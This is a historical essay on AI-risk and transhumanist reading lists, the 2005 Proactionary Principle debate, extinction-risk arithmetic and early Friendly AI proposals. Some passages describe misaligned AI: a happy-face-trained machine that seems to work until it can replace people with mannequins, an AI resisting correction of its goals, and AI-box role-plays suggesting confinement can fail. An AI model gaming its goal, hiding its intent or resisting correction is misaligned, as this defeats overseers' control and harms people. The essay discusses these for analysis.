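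Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on AI named fields he thought the work required: decision theory, probability theory, information theory, evolutionary biology, evolutionary psychology, cognitive psychology and AI itself. He believed the necessary knowledge existed but was scattered across these fields, with no curriculum to bring it together. His essay "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" recommended a similar course of study. *References & Resources for LessWrong*, a much later guide, quotes the essay's advice on heuristics and biases, probability and decision theory.

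### How far the emphasis moved

Goertzel's *Radical Futurism for Newbies* is a useful comparison because he knew both communities and wrote for the same sort of newcomer as McFadzean. He compiled it after the World Transhumanist Association renamed itself Humanity+, and preferred short, punchy articles that were not very technical.

| Subject | Extropians, 1996 | Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky, 2004–2006 | Goertzel's later list |
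|---|---|---|---|
| Life extension and cryonics | Three books | Better medicine as a result of greater intelligence | Eight articles |
| Markets, government and resources | Two books | Not among the subjects above | None on markets; one on privacy |
| Evolution | Two books | Evolutionary biology and psychology | None on biology |
| Nanotechnology | Two books | Not among the subjects above | Four articles, including one on synthetic biology |
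| Minds and machines | Two books | The main subject | Seven articles, and eight on the singularity |
| Probability, decisions and error | None | Probability theory, decision theory and cognitive biases | None |

The institute's recommendations had clearly moved from life extension and libertarian economics towards AI, probability and cognitive bias. But the institute and the Extropy Institute were separate organisations, so some of the difference was there from the beginning. The broader transhumanist curriculum survived in Goertzel's list, which had plenty on ageing and nanotechnology but nothing on how people misjudge probabilities. *Engines of Creation* is the only book he kept from the 1996 list, and he linked only to its first chapter.

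Libertarian economics had faded from both later lists, but libertarians had not disappeared. In *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, a blog discussion from October 2007, a participant arguing with a critic of transhumanism agreed that libertarian ideologues were prevalent in transhumanist circles and found them frustrating. The participant did not share their ideology, and so had little interest in attacks on it as a reason to dismiss concern about AI. By 2007 someone could know the arguments about superintelligence thoroughly and still find the politics embarrassing, whereas a newcomer who objected to Friedman in 1996 would have had trouble on the Extropians list.

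Unlike McFadzean, Goertzel also gave opponents their own section. It contains Bill Joy's essay arguing for a halt to some kinds of technology, an interview with the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and a newspaper column in which Joy and Ray Kurzweil urged the American government not to publish genetic information about dangerous viruses. Goertzel called these writers some of the more intelligent opponents of radical technology, but he headed the section "Modern-Day Luddism", which did little to encourage readers to keep an open mind. The heading fits Kurzweil particularly badly, since Goertzel recommends one of his essays elsewhere as a case for the singularity.

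### Replacing the standard text

Yudkowsky had been revising his own introductions since the 1990s. In June 1999 Emlyn O'Regan, a subscriber to the Extropians list, posted the address of a web page called "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he assumed most people there knew. He thought the address looked odd and asked if there was a more correct one. Yudkowsky replied that the correct address forwarded visitors to the one O'Regan had found. Forwarding let Yudkowsky move the page without breaking links to the forwarding address, but links to the address O'Regan had posted would still break.

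The next version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, followed in May 2000. In it, Yudkowsky (2000) announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" and asked readers to tell their friends, who should tell their own friends. He said he had published only the beginning, but he considered the finished sections complete in themselves. *The Plan to Singularity*, another of his early texts, carries a notice that parts of it are obsolete and points readers to something newer. It includes a section on how to write about the singularity, find help and avoid creating opposition.

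*Creating Friendly AI* stayed in circulation longer. By May 2004 its publisher, the institute, was already describing it as an "informal precursor" to an unfinished formal theory, but people still had links to the book for at least two more years.

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky announced his AI chapter and asked people to redirect those links to it. The owners of other websites had to change the links by hand, and nobody could change the emails that subscribers had already received. The chapter's title also changed, from "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk" in the announcement to "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" when the book came out in 2008.

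He also told anyone planning to read both chapters to begin with the one on cognitive biases. It introduced experimental research on people's predictable errors, and he thought it would be useful even to readers with no interest in global catastrophes. In 2000 he had wanted readers to learn how to build a mind, but now he wanted them to learn first about the errors in their own thinking. This is better evidence of a real change in emphasis than the comparison between organisations, because the same person chose the texts both times.

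The replacement helped newcomers, who could read the two chapters in a couple of evenings, whereas the twelve Extropian books would have taken most people months. It also spared them from learning ideas the writer no longer held. But it made criticism harder, because a critic could spend weeks on a long book and then hear that it was out of date. Critics who kept up could object to the new text, as Hibbard did the day after the announcement.

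The AI chapter stayed on reading lists for years. *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, a later list on LessWrong, recommends Yudkowsky's blog posts as the main introduction to the problem and the 2008 chapter as a shorter one, then lists readings on decision theory.

### Shulman's advice and Matheny's complaint

Exactly a year after Yudkowsky's announcement, Carl Shulman recommended the same two chapters to a different audience on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by how much they add to total well-being. Shulman later became an influential researcher in effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* (2023) gives the comment's title as "re: optimal action" and its date as 4 June 2007.

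Shulman wrote that after years of studying existential risks he had concluded that the greatest was an AI with badly specified goals. He thought the stakes were many orders of magnitude greater than those of good conventional projects such as vaccine research, and that disaster was much more probable than from risks such as an asteroid impact. He argued that even utilitarians who doubted that anyone would build such an AI in the coming decades should therefore put significant effort into learning about it. He suggested starting with two articles by Yudkowsky, reading the one on biases before the one on AI, as Yudkowsky had recommended.

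He did not try to prove all this in one comment. He expected the articles to give readers enough reason to study further, and he personally assured them that it was worthwhile. Finney had faced the same difficulty in 1996. The case was too long for a message, so newcomers had to trust someone's judgment about what was worth reading before they could check it.

A user called "gaverick" replied. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* identifies him as Jason Gaverick Matheny, who was then also writing about extinction risk. He was inclined to agree with Shulman and had already read the AI chapter, some of the institute's other essays and some messages on SL4. But he wrote that when he forwarded them to other people, "their informality fails to impress", and he asked for a more rigorous discussion of the danger. Shulman asked in reply whether he had read Bostrom's work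 on the subject, and added that Kurzweil had relevant information on computing power and brain imaging.

The exchange survives partly because blakestacey, a contributor to the forum awful.systems, copied it out to make fun of it. People there found the recommendation of Kurzweil especially funny. Shulman had suggested him only for facts about hardware and brain scanning, but Matheny had asked for a rigorous account of why an AI might be dangerous, which Kurzweil's data on computing power could not provide.

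The shared reading saved time. Matheny could say in one sentence what he had read, and the two began discussing the weakness of the available texts instead of arguing over whether a superintelligent AI was possible. Finney had hoped books would do much the same for the Extropians. But Finney had also said that the Extropians list was not meant to gain converts, and Matheny needed something that would persuade people who had no interest in the subject. Many of SL4's members knew the writer and his vocabulary, so they could overlook an informal style that Matheny's acquaintances had no such reason to excuse.

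Matheny had already written a more conventional paper, "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction." A version was online by October 2006 at Accelerating Future, the site where Anissimov had his home page, and the academic journal *Risk Analysis* published the paper in 2007. It made a general case for spending money to prevent extinction, so it did not fill the gap he had described in the literature on AI.

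Goertzel later made a related complaint in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the institute's position anywhere. He asked readers to send him a link if he was wrong. Until then, he thought, anyone who wanted such an argument had to construct it themselves. This was a more serious criticism than Matheny's, because a more formal style would not have answered it.

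The page for would-be AI programmers aged worst. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) describes a conversation with a machine-learning researcher who thought the page was obviously the work of a crank and had a low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything associated with him, including effective altruism. The blogger who reported this at first thought the page was a parody. By then it was more than thirteen years old, and its phrase "any decent True Hacker" had been written for a small group of enthusiasts. One researcher's reaction is only slight evidence of how the profession saw the page, but it shows the risk of leaving recruitment material online long after the recruitment has ended.

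### Bibliographies of global catastrophe

A reading list devoted to global catastrophic risks existed by about 2008, the year of the Oxford volume. Seth Baum, who had also created the original Felicifia, compiled the fullest early bibliography. His *Bibliography* (Baum, 2011) has 115 entries and an introductory note dated 12 July 2011. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, founded after he made the list, republished it and invited additions.

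Baum wanted to help researchers find work scattered among many disciplines, and to answer people who believed that hardly anyone had written about the subject. Unlike McFadzean and Shulman, he was not offering a course for beginners. He listed the 115 entries alphabetically without comments, so a newcomer could not tell which to read first.

Baum's bibliography included general discussions of global catastrophe and left out most works on a single risk. This rule explains why Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and the works of Drexler and Moravec are absent, but not why Yudkowsky's other chapter, on how biases affect people's judgment of global risks in general, has no separate entry. Baum listed the book that contained it, but he also listed the book's introduction separately. A researcher working from the bibliography would not have come across Yudkowsky's name, although utilitarians on Baum's own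 forum had been recommending both chapters in 2007.

Much of the listed literature came from outside the mailing lists. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote 13 of the entries, but Bruce Tonn, an academic who published mostly in the journal *Futures*, wrote or co-wrote 11, and Leslie wrote eight. The oldest entry is a 1974 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, followed by a 1979 report on risks to humankind for the US Congress. Hanson, a regular on the mailing lists, has one entry, an unpublished critique of the doomsday argument, which uses probability to conclude that humanity may die out sooner than people expect. The entries also include Matheny's paper in *Risk Analysis*.

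Baum was also more generous to dissenters than the earlier compilers were. He listed several philosophers who disputed the doomsday argument. His bibliography included David Benatar's book arguing that coming into existence is always a harm, Baum's own reply to it, and a paper in which James Lenman argued that it doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided it is not very soon. The American judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* appears with four reviews. A bibliography can include dissent more easily than a beginners' list can, because its compiler doesn't have to worry about putting readers off.

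### Self-citation and lost links

Compilers who wrote about these subjects recommended their own work. Goertzel wrote or co-wrote five of the 41 items on his list for newcomers, including one with Loosemore, whom Yudkowsky had banned from SL4. Baum was responsible for four of the 115 items on his list. *References & Resources for LessWrong* includes the site's wiki, its main series of essays in several formats, Yudkowsky's home page, an index of all his posts and a diagram of how the posts depend on one another.

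The institute could not entirely avoid recommending its own circle's work, because in 2004 few other people were writing about how to make a superintelligent AI safe. A writer's own introduction can also lead readers to independent work, as the chapter on biases did by summarising decades of experiments by psychologists who had no connection with SL4. The greater danger was in reading about AI itself. A newcomer could read the institute's explanation of the singularity, its case for Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, and count them as three independent sources when they all came from the same small group.

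Such recommendations could disappear along with the site that hosted them, as happened with Felicifia. In *felicifia a utilitarianism forum*, a discussion on LessWrong, one person complained that a Felicifia post they had replied to had disappeared and that they could not find it through Google. Another explained that there had been two sites of that name and the original had gone "extinct around 2007". The original site's pages evidently lasted somewhat longer than its discussions, because the Internet Archive was still copying them in August 2009. The archive had copied Shulman's comment in September 2007, three months after he wrote it.

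A full citation is much more durable than a link, which can break or get lost when text is quoted. If Baum's web address for Matheny's paper stops working, a reader still has the journal, volume and page numbers. Shulman's comment referred only to "the two articles below", and the links were missing when blakestacey quoted it, so blakestacey had to add a note saying that Yudkowsky had written the articles.

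## The 2005 dispute over precaution and forecasting

People also used the lists to test their writing before publishing it. On 8 November 2005, Max More sent extropy-chat an almost finished statement of his Proactionary Principle, the centre of a book he had half written, and asked for comments. Within six hours, Hal Finney had questioned the forecasting methods behind it, and Yudkowsky had argued that it would prepare people badly for any danger that could cause human extinction.

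### The precautionary principle and More's alternative

The precautionary principle is a rule for activities that might harm health or the environment when the science is unsettled. Governments and campaigners have written looser and stricter versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The later Wingspread Declaration leaves out the conditions about seriousness and cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Wingspread would be much stricter on a company with a new genetically modified crop, because any threat of harm could justify restrictions until the company had shown that the crop was safe.

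More developed his alternative from discussions at the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in February 2004. By May, a post on the life-extension site Fight Aging!, *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), had brought it to readers outside the institute. The post presented it as an answer to "anti-biotech, luddite groups" and other opponents of medical research.

The first public draft of More's *The Proactionary Principle* made six objections to the precautionary principle, most of them about how unevenly it counts harms. More argued that its supporters imagine the worst that could follow from a new technology but assume that nothing terrible will follow from doing without it. In his view, they also overlook natural dangers such as infection and famine, and the harm that regulation does when it makes people poorer and therefore less healthy. If earlier generations had applied the principle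 widely, he wrote, people would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

These objections work well against the Wingspread statement but less well against the Rio Declaration, whose cost-effectiveness clause More quoted. He also complained that the precautionary principle unfairly made innovators prove their case, but then placed the same burden on anyone who wanted a restriction. When neither side can prove its case, the choice of who bears the burden of proof largely decides the outcome.

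The first draft of More's *The Proactionary Principle* had seven parts. In version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, More said there were nine parts but listed ten. He posted another ten-part draft to extropy-chat at 15:44 GMT on 8 November, but linked to the seven-part text as the previous version.

Under the November draft, decision-makers would forecast a technology's effects using an explicit, public procedure that included disinterested experts and a devil's advocate. They would consider restrictions only if the possible harm had "both significant probability and severity". They would deal with immediate threats before distant ones and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and would revisit each decision when conditions changed.

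### Inside and outside forecasts

Members of extropy-chat had spent part of October arguing about whether anyone could make such forecasts well. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, posted on 11 October, Hanson (2005) quoted a book review that described a paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo. The paper, "Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts", dates from 1993, according to *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page for effective altruists.

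People make an inside forecast by studying the case in front of them and imagining how it will unfold, including the obstacles and how they will overcome them. They make an outside forecast by setting aside most of those details and looking up how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky later gave the example, in his LessWrong essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, of students who expected to finish a piece of work ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Their expectation was an inside forecast. An outside forecast would have used the dates on which they had finished earlier assignments, and would have been correct if they had usually finished a day early.

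Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside method was much more likely than the inside method to give a realistic estimate when people used both with equal skill. Hanson asked whether the list's members overestimated technical change because they imagined the process that would produce an invention instead of looking at how long similar inventions had taken.

The next morning, More endorsed the outside view and sent a summary of an article he had written in 2004. The article recommended combining the outside view with a "premortem", in which planners, before starting a project, look for reasons it might fail. He thought outside forecasts were especially valuable for projects of a kind a company had never attempted.

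Yudkowsky disagreed about AI. He argued that no past situation was similar enough to provide an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson replied that researchers could still form one by collecting cases in which someone had predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it, then counting how many of the events happened and how long they took.

Yudkowsky replied on 12 October that Hanson had chosen this class with a good idea of what he would find in it. He asked why Hanson had not picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No book listed the relevant cases, so a researcher would have to decide which ones counted and would probably remember those that supported his thesis. Yudkowsky took an outside view to mean asking an expert what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

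Hanson answered two and a half hours later with a passage from the paper, in which Kahneman and Lovallo warned that people normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about comparable ones. Hanson added that the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement.

Hanson read the paper correctly, since it did not limit the outside view to near-identical cases. But its evidence came largely from business, where forecasters can find many earlier projects. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who put a date on AI's arrival was bound to fail, so he was not defending inside forecasts of it.

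### Two replies to More

Finney answered More's November message in just under four hours. He thought More's principle was much better than the precautionary principle and did not want to delay it. But he pointed out that some of its advice amounted to setting up scenarios, judging their probable outcomes and deciding on that basis, which was inside forecasting, the weaker of the two methods in October's paper. He admitted that he had no agreed alternative, because the October thread had ended without a consensus on whether disruptive technologies had useful precedents.

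Finney also worried about incentives. Kahneman and Lovallo had described executives who avoid reasonable gambles because a great failure could end their careers, while an equally great success would bring a smaller reward. Inside forecasts might partly offset this timidity, since they make projects look safer than they are. Finney thought regulators faced even worse incentives than executives, because they were blamed for approving something harmful and got almost no credit for approving something beneficial. Even if a government adopted More's principle, its regulators could therefore still refuse too much.

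As a toy example, Finney imagined regulators who profited from the benefits of the technologies they allowed and paid for the harm. He also asked for support for "idea futures", markets in which people bet on predictions, and for research into which forecasting methods worked.

More had little reason to resist the point about forecasting. He had lectured on choosing better methods in July and praised the outside view in October. He had not included these ideas in the November draft, but in the published version, More (2006) complained that regulators rarely asked which forecasting procedures social scientists had found to be best, and recommended Scott Armstrong's book *Principles of Forecasting*.

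At 21:24, Yudkowsky agreed with Finney about the biases and added another, "defensibility". He argued that people often do a cost-benefit analysis to calm their anxiety or protect themselves from blame, and that it can do both without making anyone safer. As an example, he said he had written a careful analysis of risks and benefits for *Creating Friendly AI*, then realised that "Nature would have gone ahead and killed you anyway". He argued that anybody can perform a risk analysis, because it only requires putting numbers on one's ignorance, but surviving may require knowledge that nobody has.

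Yudkowsky then separated two kinds of loss. Humanity survives 55 million deaths every year, so he thought it right to weigh a medicine's possible side effects against the lives it would probably save. If a drug saves 20,000 people and kills 2,000, approving it saves a net 18,000, and a regulator who approves many such drugs can make up for an occasional disaster. He accepted that the Proactionary Principle would sometimes kill a few thousand people in public view. He believed the precautionary principle killed many more, "but silently".

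Extinction cannot be averaged out in this way, because no later success can make up for it. Yudkowsky compared the human species to a person who does not age but will eventually die in an accident. Once an existential risk becomes possible, he wrote, it is a death sentence for humankind "unless the window of vulnerability is bounded, and small". He called More's principle the creed of someone "who can never really be hurt".

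### The arithmetic of a recurring danger

Yudkowsky gave no figures, but the calculation behind his comparison is short. If the chance of extinction is *h* each year, humanity's chance of surviving one year is 1 − *h*. To survive *n* years, it has to survive each of them, so the chance is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Risk each year | Years of danger | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 95.1% |
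| 0.1% | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1% | 50 | 60.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% |

An annual risk of one in a thousand is more dangerous over a thousand years than a risk ten times as large over fifty. At any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time. Reducing the risk without ending it only delays that outcome, so Yudkowsky needed the period of danger to end.

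Humanity could survive a danger that never ends, as long as the danger shrinks fast enough. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% in the first year and falls by 2% each year, so that the second year's risk is 0.98%. The yearly risks then add up to 50 percentage points over all future time, and humanity has about a 61% chance of never dying out from this cause.

The formula also assumes that people know the yearly risk. If they think it equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, their average estimate is 0.1%. The table gives a 36.8% chance of surviving a thousand years at that risk, but the chance here is about 57%, because half of the possibilities involve no danger.

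### More's revised text

More may have replied on the list, but a later version of the principle is better evidence of what he took from the criticism. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, More (2008) condensed the principle to one sentence: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." He kept ten parts, but wrote that the exact wording mattered less than the ideas.

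| Part | What More asked for in 2008 | Main change since November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guard the freedom to innovate | People who propose restrictions must prove their case | None of substance |
| 2. Use best objective methods | Explicit, scientific forecasts, with checks against bias | The methods must be the best validated available |
| 3. Be comprehensive | Consider every reasonable option, lost opportunities and indirect effects | None |
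| 4. Embrace input | Consider everyone affected and let them take part | Their legitimate representatives may speak for them |
| 5. Simplify | Use no more complexity than necessary | The other parts help determine what is necessary |
| 6. Prioritise and triage | Put health before the environment, immediate threats before remote ones and proven threats before hypothetical ones | No separate priority for humans and other intelligent life; more weight on feasible measures |
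| 7. Apply measures proportionally | Restrict only when harm is both significantly likely and severe | Restrictions must be as narrow as possible |
| 8. Respect diversity in values | Let people make their own trade-offs where feasible | The trade-offs should be reasonable and informed |
| 9. Treat symmetrically | Judge natural and technological risks alike | None |
| 10. Revisit and refresh | Set a trigger for reviewing the decision | The review must come early enough for affordable correction |

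The change to the second part partly meets Finney's objection, since a regulator looking for the best-validated method would soon find the research on outside forecasts. But More did not mention those forecasts by name or address regulators' incentives. The addition to the tenth part would help with a technology whose harm builds up slowly, but not with a disaster that leaves no one to make the correction. More added no exception for extinction anywhere else.

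### Where the arguments hold

Yudkowsky was right about this gap. He relied on the distinction in Bostrom's grid between endurable and terminal losses, and More's rules fit only the endurable kind. A regulator could dismiss a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction as insignificant, although over a thousand years extinction would be more likely than not. Extinction also remains hypothetical until it happens, so More's priorities would always rank it below proven dangers. More did favour action against irreversible harm, but only as one of several considerations, and the others could weigh against acting.

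Yudkowsky went too far, however, when he wrote that humanity had to survive "at all costs". That doesn't help people choose when every option carries some risk of extinction. Suppose people already face a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a new technology would halve it but has a 1% chance of killing everyone on first use. Without the technology, they have a 36.8% chance of surviving a thousand years. With it, they have about a 60% chance. People who refused to do anything that might cause extinction would reject the technology and be more likely to die out. Here More is right to insist on counting the harms of inaction, although he had poverty and disease in mind.

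Finney's proposals suit ordinary risks better than extreme ones. Regulators might well approve more good medicines if they shared in the benefits, but nobody could fine them for a decision that led to human extinction. Bets on extinction have the same problem, since the people who predicted it could not collect their winnings.

The October argument about comparison classes matters most for dangers without a precedent. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that human extinction has a base rate of zero, so estimates of the threat from technology should start from zero. But if the comparison class is all species, nearly every one that has ever lived is extinct. Both base rates are true, but neither gives the risk from a technology that does not yet exist.

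In his LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". One member of the site had classed the singularity with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson classed it with four earlier transitions after which growth sped up: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. A singularity looks absurd if it belongs to the first class, but like an occasional event if it belongs to the second.

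Yudkowsky had a good case that people can choose a comparison class to suit their conclusion, but they can choose the details of a scenario just as freely. A commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* reminded him of Tetlock's finding that simple statistical models generally beat experts on political events, and that experts with a single coherent ideology did particularly badly. A person who rejects every comparison class therefore has no good reason to trust their own story about the future.

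If neither method gives a reliable number, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Nobody can show that a restriction meets More's test of significant probability, so his principle lets the technology go ahead. That rule is reasonable for a medicine that regulators can withdraw, but poor for a machine whose first failure could kill everyone.

### More and Yudkowsky on AI, 2025–2026

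Two decades later they still disagreed. In 2023 More published an essay on AI called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, thought the essay deserved attention but disagreed with three key aspects of it. The first was its implication that humanity could only stop advanced AI out of fear or hurry to obtain its benefits.

In June 2025, More began a series on the singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In the first part, he argued that economics and other non-technical factors would slow AI's practical effects. Later that year, in a post excerpted on Reletter, he rejected two comparisons that people use to support a pause in AI development: the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He wrote that both cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable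 risks, whereas AI was "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain". By Yudkowsky's 2005 reasoning, this uncertainty would be a reason for more caution.

Yudkowsky set out his position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares. A largely favourable review, *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, explains that "it" means superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques and under anything like present conditions. According to a hostile review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the book's proposals include an immediate end to AI research, a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and an international coalition that would destroy rogue data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war.

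The two men debated online with Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More on 9 January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a self-described hardline supporter of AI, reports More's argument that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate, adds that More thought only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, which would itself be an existential threat to freedom. He also doubted that many AIs with different training would all turn against humanity.

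Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would be as dangerous as an AI with one. He expected disaster from any "black box" method, one that produces a system its makers don't understand. He told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences".

That is probably only part of the explanation. Max More counts deaths from ageing among people now alive as a harm caused by delay, while Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2005 that the species survives tens of millions of deaths a year. Two people who agreed on the chance of extinction could still disagree about how much of that risk to accept for a cure for ageing, depending on how much they cared about future generations.

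Yudkowsky's preferred policy was a treaty under which the United States and China would build no superintelligence and would bomb the data centres of any country that did. Sandberg took treaties seriously but warned that AI was becoming more efficient and therefore harder to monitor. By the same arithmetic used in 2005, a treaty with a 1% chance of failing each year would have about a 40% chance of failing within fifty years, so it could only delay superintelligence. Yudkowsky had some hope of using the delay to make humans more intelligent. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people who would modify one of the group, check the result and continue cautiously until they were clever enough to work out how to make an AI safe.

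## Arguments about AI, and the 2006 exchange over machine values

When Yudkowsky warned extropy-chat in 2005 about losses that no later success could make up for, he had already spent several years working on one such danger, a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. When he was younger, he had expected any superintelligence to be benevolent, and his messages to SL4 show how far he moved from that belief. In June 2006 he argued with Bill Hibbard, who thought a machine could learn to care about people by learning to recognise when they were happy.

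### From automatic benevolence to designed goals

On 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky admitted to SL4 that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. The 1999 charter of the Singularitarian list called for reaching the singularity quickly, which makes sense if greater intelligence always brings greater kindness, but the charter does not prove that he believed this.

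He also explained that his mistake grew out of disagreeing with his parents and other people, who had told him over and over that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about humans, and while arguing against them he convinced himself of a false belief about machines. Members of the Extropians list had also pestered him about the question, but he thought he would have made the mistake without them.

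By 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had accepted that programmers would have to give an AI good goals. By the end of 2004 he had raised his standards again. He told SL4 that he missed the days when he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", and that he now meant to use only algorithms whose workings he understood, all within one complete theory. Under that standard, a safe AI was harder to build than a dangerous one, which somebody might arrive at by trial and error.

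Yudkowsky was replying to Justin Corwin, who had written an essay on how to explain the economic value of AI to investors. Corwin wanted a conservative account of what AI was likely to do, and left safety for other discussions. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would turn the solar system into paperclips. He thought Corwin could not add safety to the plan later, because a person who starts by trying to persuade investors has already chosen the plan for other reasons.

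Yudkowsky also complained that cautious writers counted the same doubt several times. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will become powerful enough to remake the solar system, and that if it does, three further events would each be independently 90% likely. The chance that all of this happens is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%. Someone who counts the original doubt again at every step gets (0.5 × 0.9)³, or about 9%. He advised writers to allow for doubt about an assumption once, when deciding how much a plan matters, and then to plan as if the assumption were true.

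### *Creating Friendly AI* and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described an AI whose only top-level goal was to be Friendly. It would pursue everything else, including its own survival, only as a means to that goal. He thought people expected machines to be selfish or resentful because evolution had made humans that way, and that an AI would have neither trait unless somebody built it in.

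The AI would treat its programmers' statements about Friendliness as evidence about a goal they were trying to describe, not as a finished definition. If a programmer later said that an instruction had been badly worded, the AI would have a reason to accept the correction, because a better description would help it pursue that goal. An AI that took its first instructions as the definition of its goal would have a reason to resist, since any change would count as a loss by its existing standards. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider what had caused its programmers' statements, so that it could discount their typing errors and prejudices and eventually look for mistakes in its own design.

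Hibbard criticised the institute's approach on SL4 in May 2003, in a thread called "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". He expected the first intelligent machines to appear in a wealthy, open society where they could not stay secret for long, and he saw their safety largely as a matter of public policy. On 29 May, Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's own design, in which experts on human behaviour would train a machine to value happy faces, voices and body language. He wrote that a drug could satisfy such a machine, and so could quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard replied the next day, first claiming that a simulation model of the world is the essence of intelligence. Both men had therefore made their main arguments three years before the better-known exchange.

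In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed another way to choose an AI's goal, which he first called Collective Volition and later Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes largely agreed. His simplest example is a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to values, since a person might give up a prejudice after learning more. The programmers would not have to settle all of ethics beforehand, and rival groups would have less reason to fight over whose ethics the machine should have.

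Messages on SL4 raised difficulties for this idea, even when their writers had other subjects in mind. If many people shared Sebastian Hagen's wish to become an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind, an AI that faithfully followed their extrapolated wishes would bring about one of the disasters in Bostrom's catalogue. Robin Lee Powell told the list in 2006 that he cared about what people say they want, but an AI that extrapolates can overrule what people say on the grounds that wiser versions of them would have said something else. Goertzel later suggested a more modest alternative that would combine the values people hold now.

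The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's standard for starting a Friendly AI. He told SL4 in December 2004 that he would start one only after making a very strong prediction about its effects, although the prediction might be abstract. The proposal relies on a machine to work out what a wiser humanity would want, but people would hardly need the machine if they could predict the answer themselves.

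Some members looked for safeguards in case the design failed. Rolf Nelson suggested that people could commit to simulating hostile AIs after building a Friendly one, and to rewarding those that spared humanity. A real hostile AI might then be lenient because it could not tell whether it was in a simulation. The AI-box role-plays suggested that confining an AI might not be enough.

### The two draft chapters

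When Yudkowsky announced his two draft chapters on 4 June 2006, he asked readers to point out gross mistakes while he could still correct them. The chapters belong together because he expected people to misjudge AI for the same reasons they misjudge other things.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, begins by observing that few people would want to destroy the world, so anyone who destroys it will probably do so by mistake. He then reviews experiments on mistakes. In one, students judged whether a city was negligent for not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who also heard that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city negligent. The figure was 56% in a third group, whom the experimenters had also told to avoid hindsight.

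He argued that people are likely to underestimate the total risk of human extinction because of how they combine probabilities. They overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. Seven independent events that are each 90% likely will all happen only about 48% of the time. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, at least one will happen about 52% of the time. Extinction is a case of the second kind, since humanity could die out from any of the causes in Bostrom's book or from one that nobody had listed.

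The chapter also answers Loosemore's proposal on SL4 that "bank teller" in the Linda problem means a bank teller who is not a feminist. Yudkowsky relied on the second experiment from that quarrel, a bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, which leaves much less room for a misunderstanding about words. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% bet on the sequence GRGRRR over RGRRR, although the longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green roll in front. For any given run of rolls, theshorter sequence has a chance of 2 in 243 and the longer one 4 in 729, which is a third less.

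Yudkowsky opened the AI chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human minds are built alike, which he explained with genetics. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. A complex adaptation therefore becomes useful only when nearly everyone has its parts. AIs need not share this common design, so the same method fails with them.

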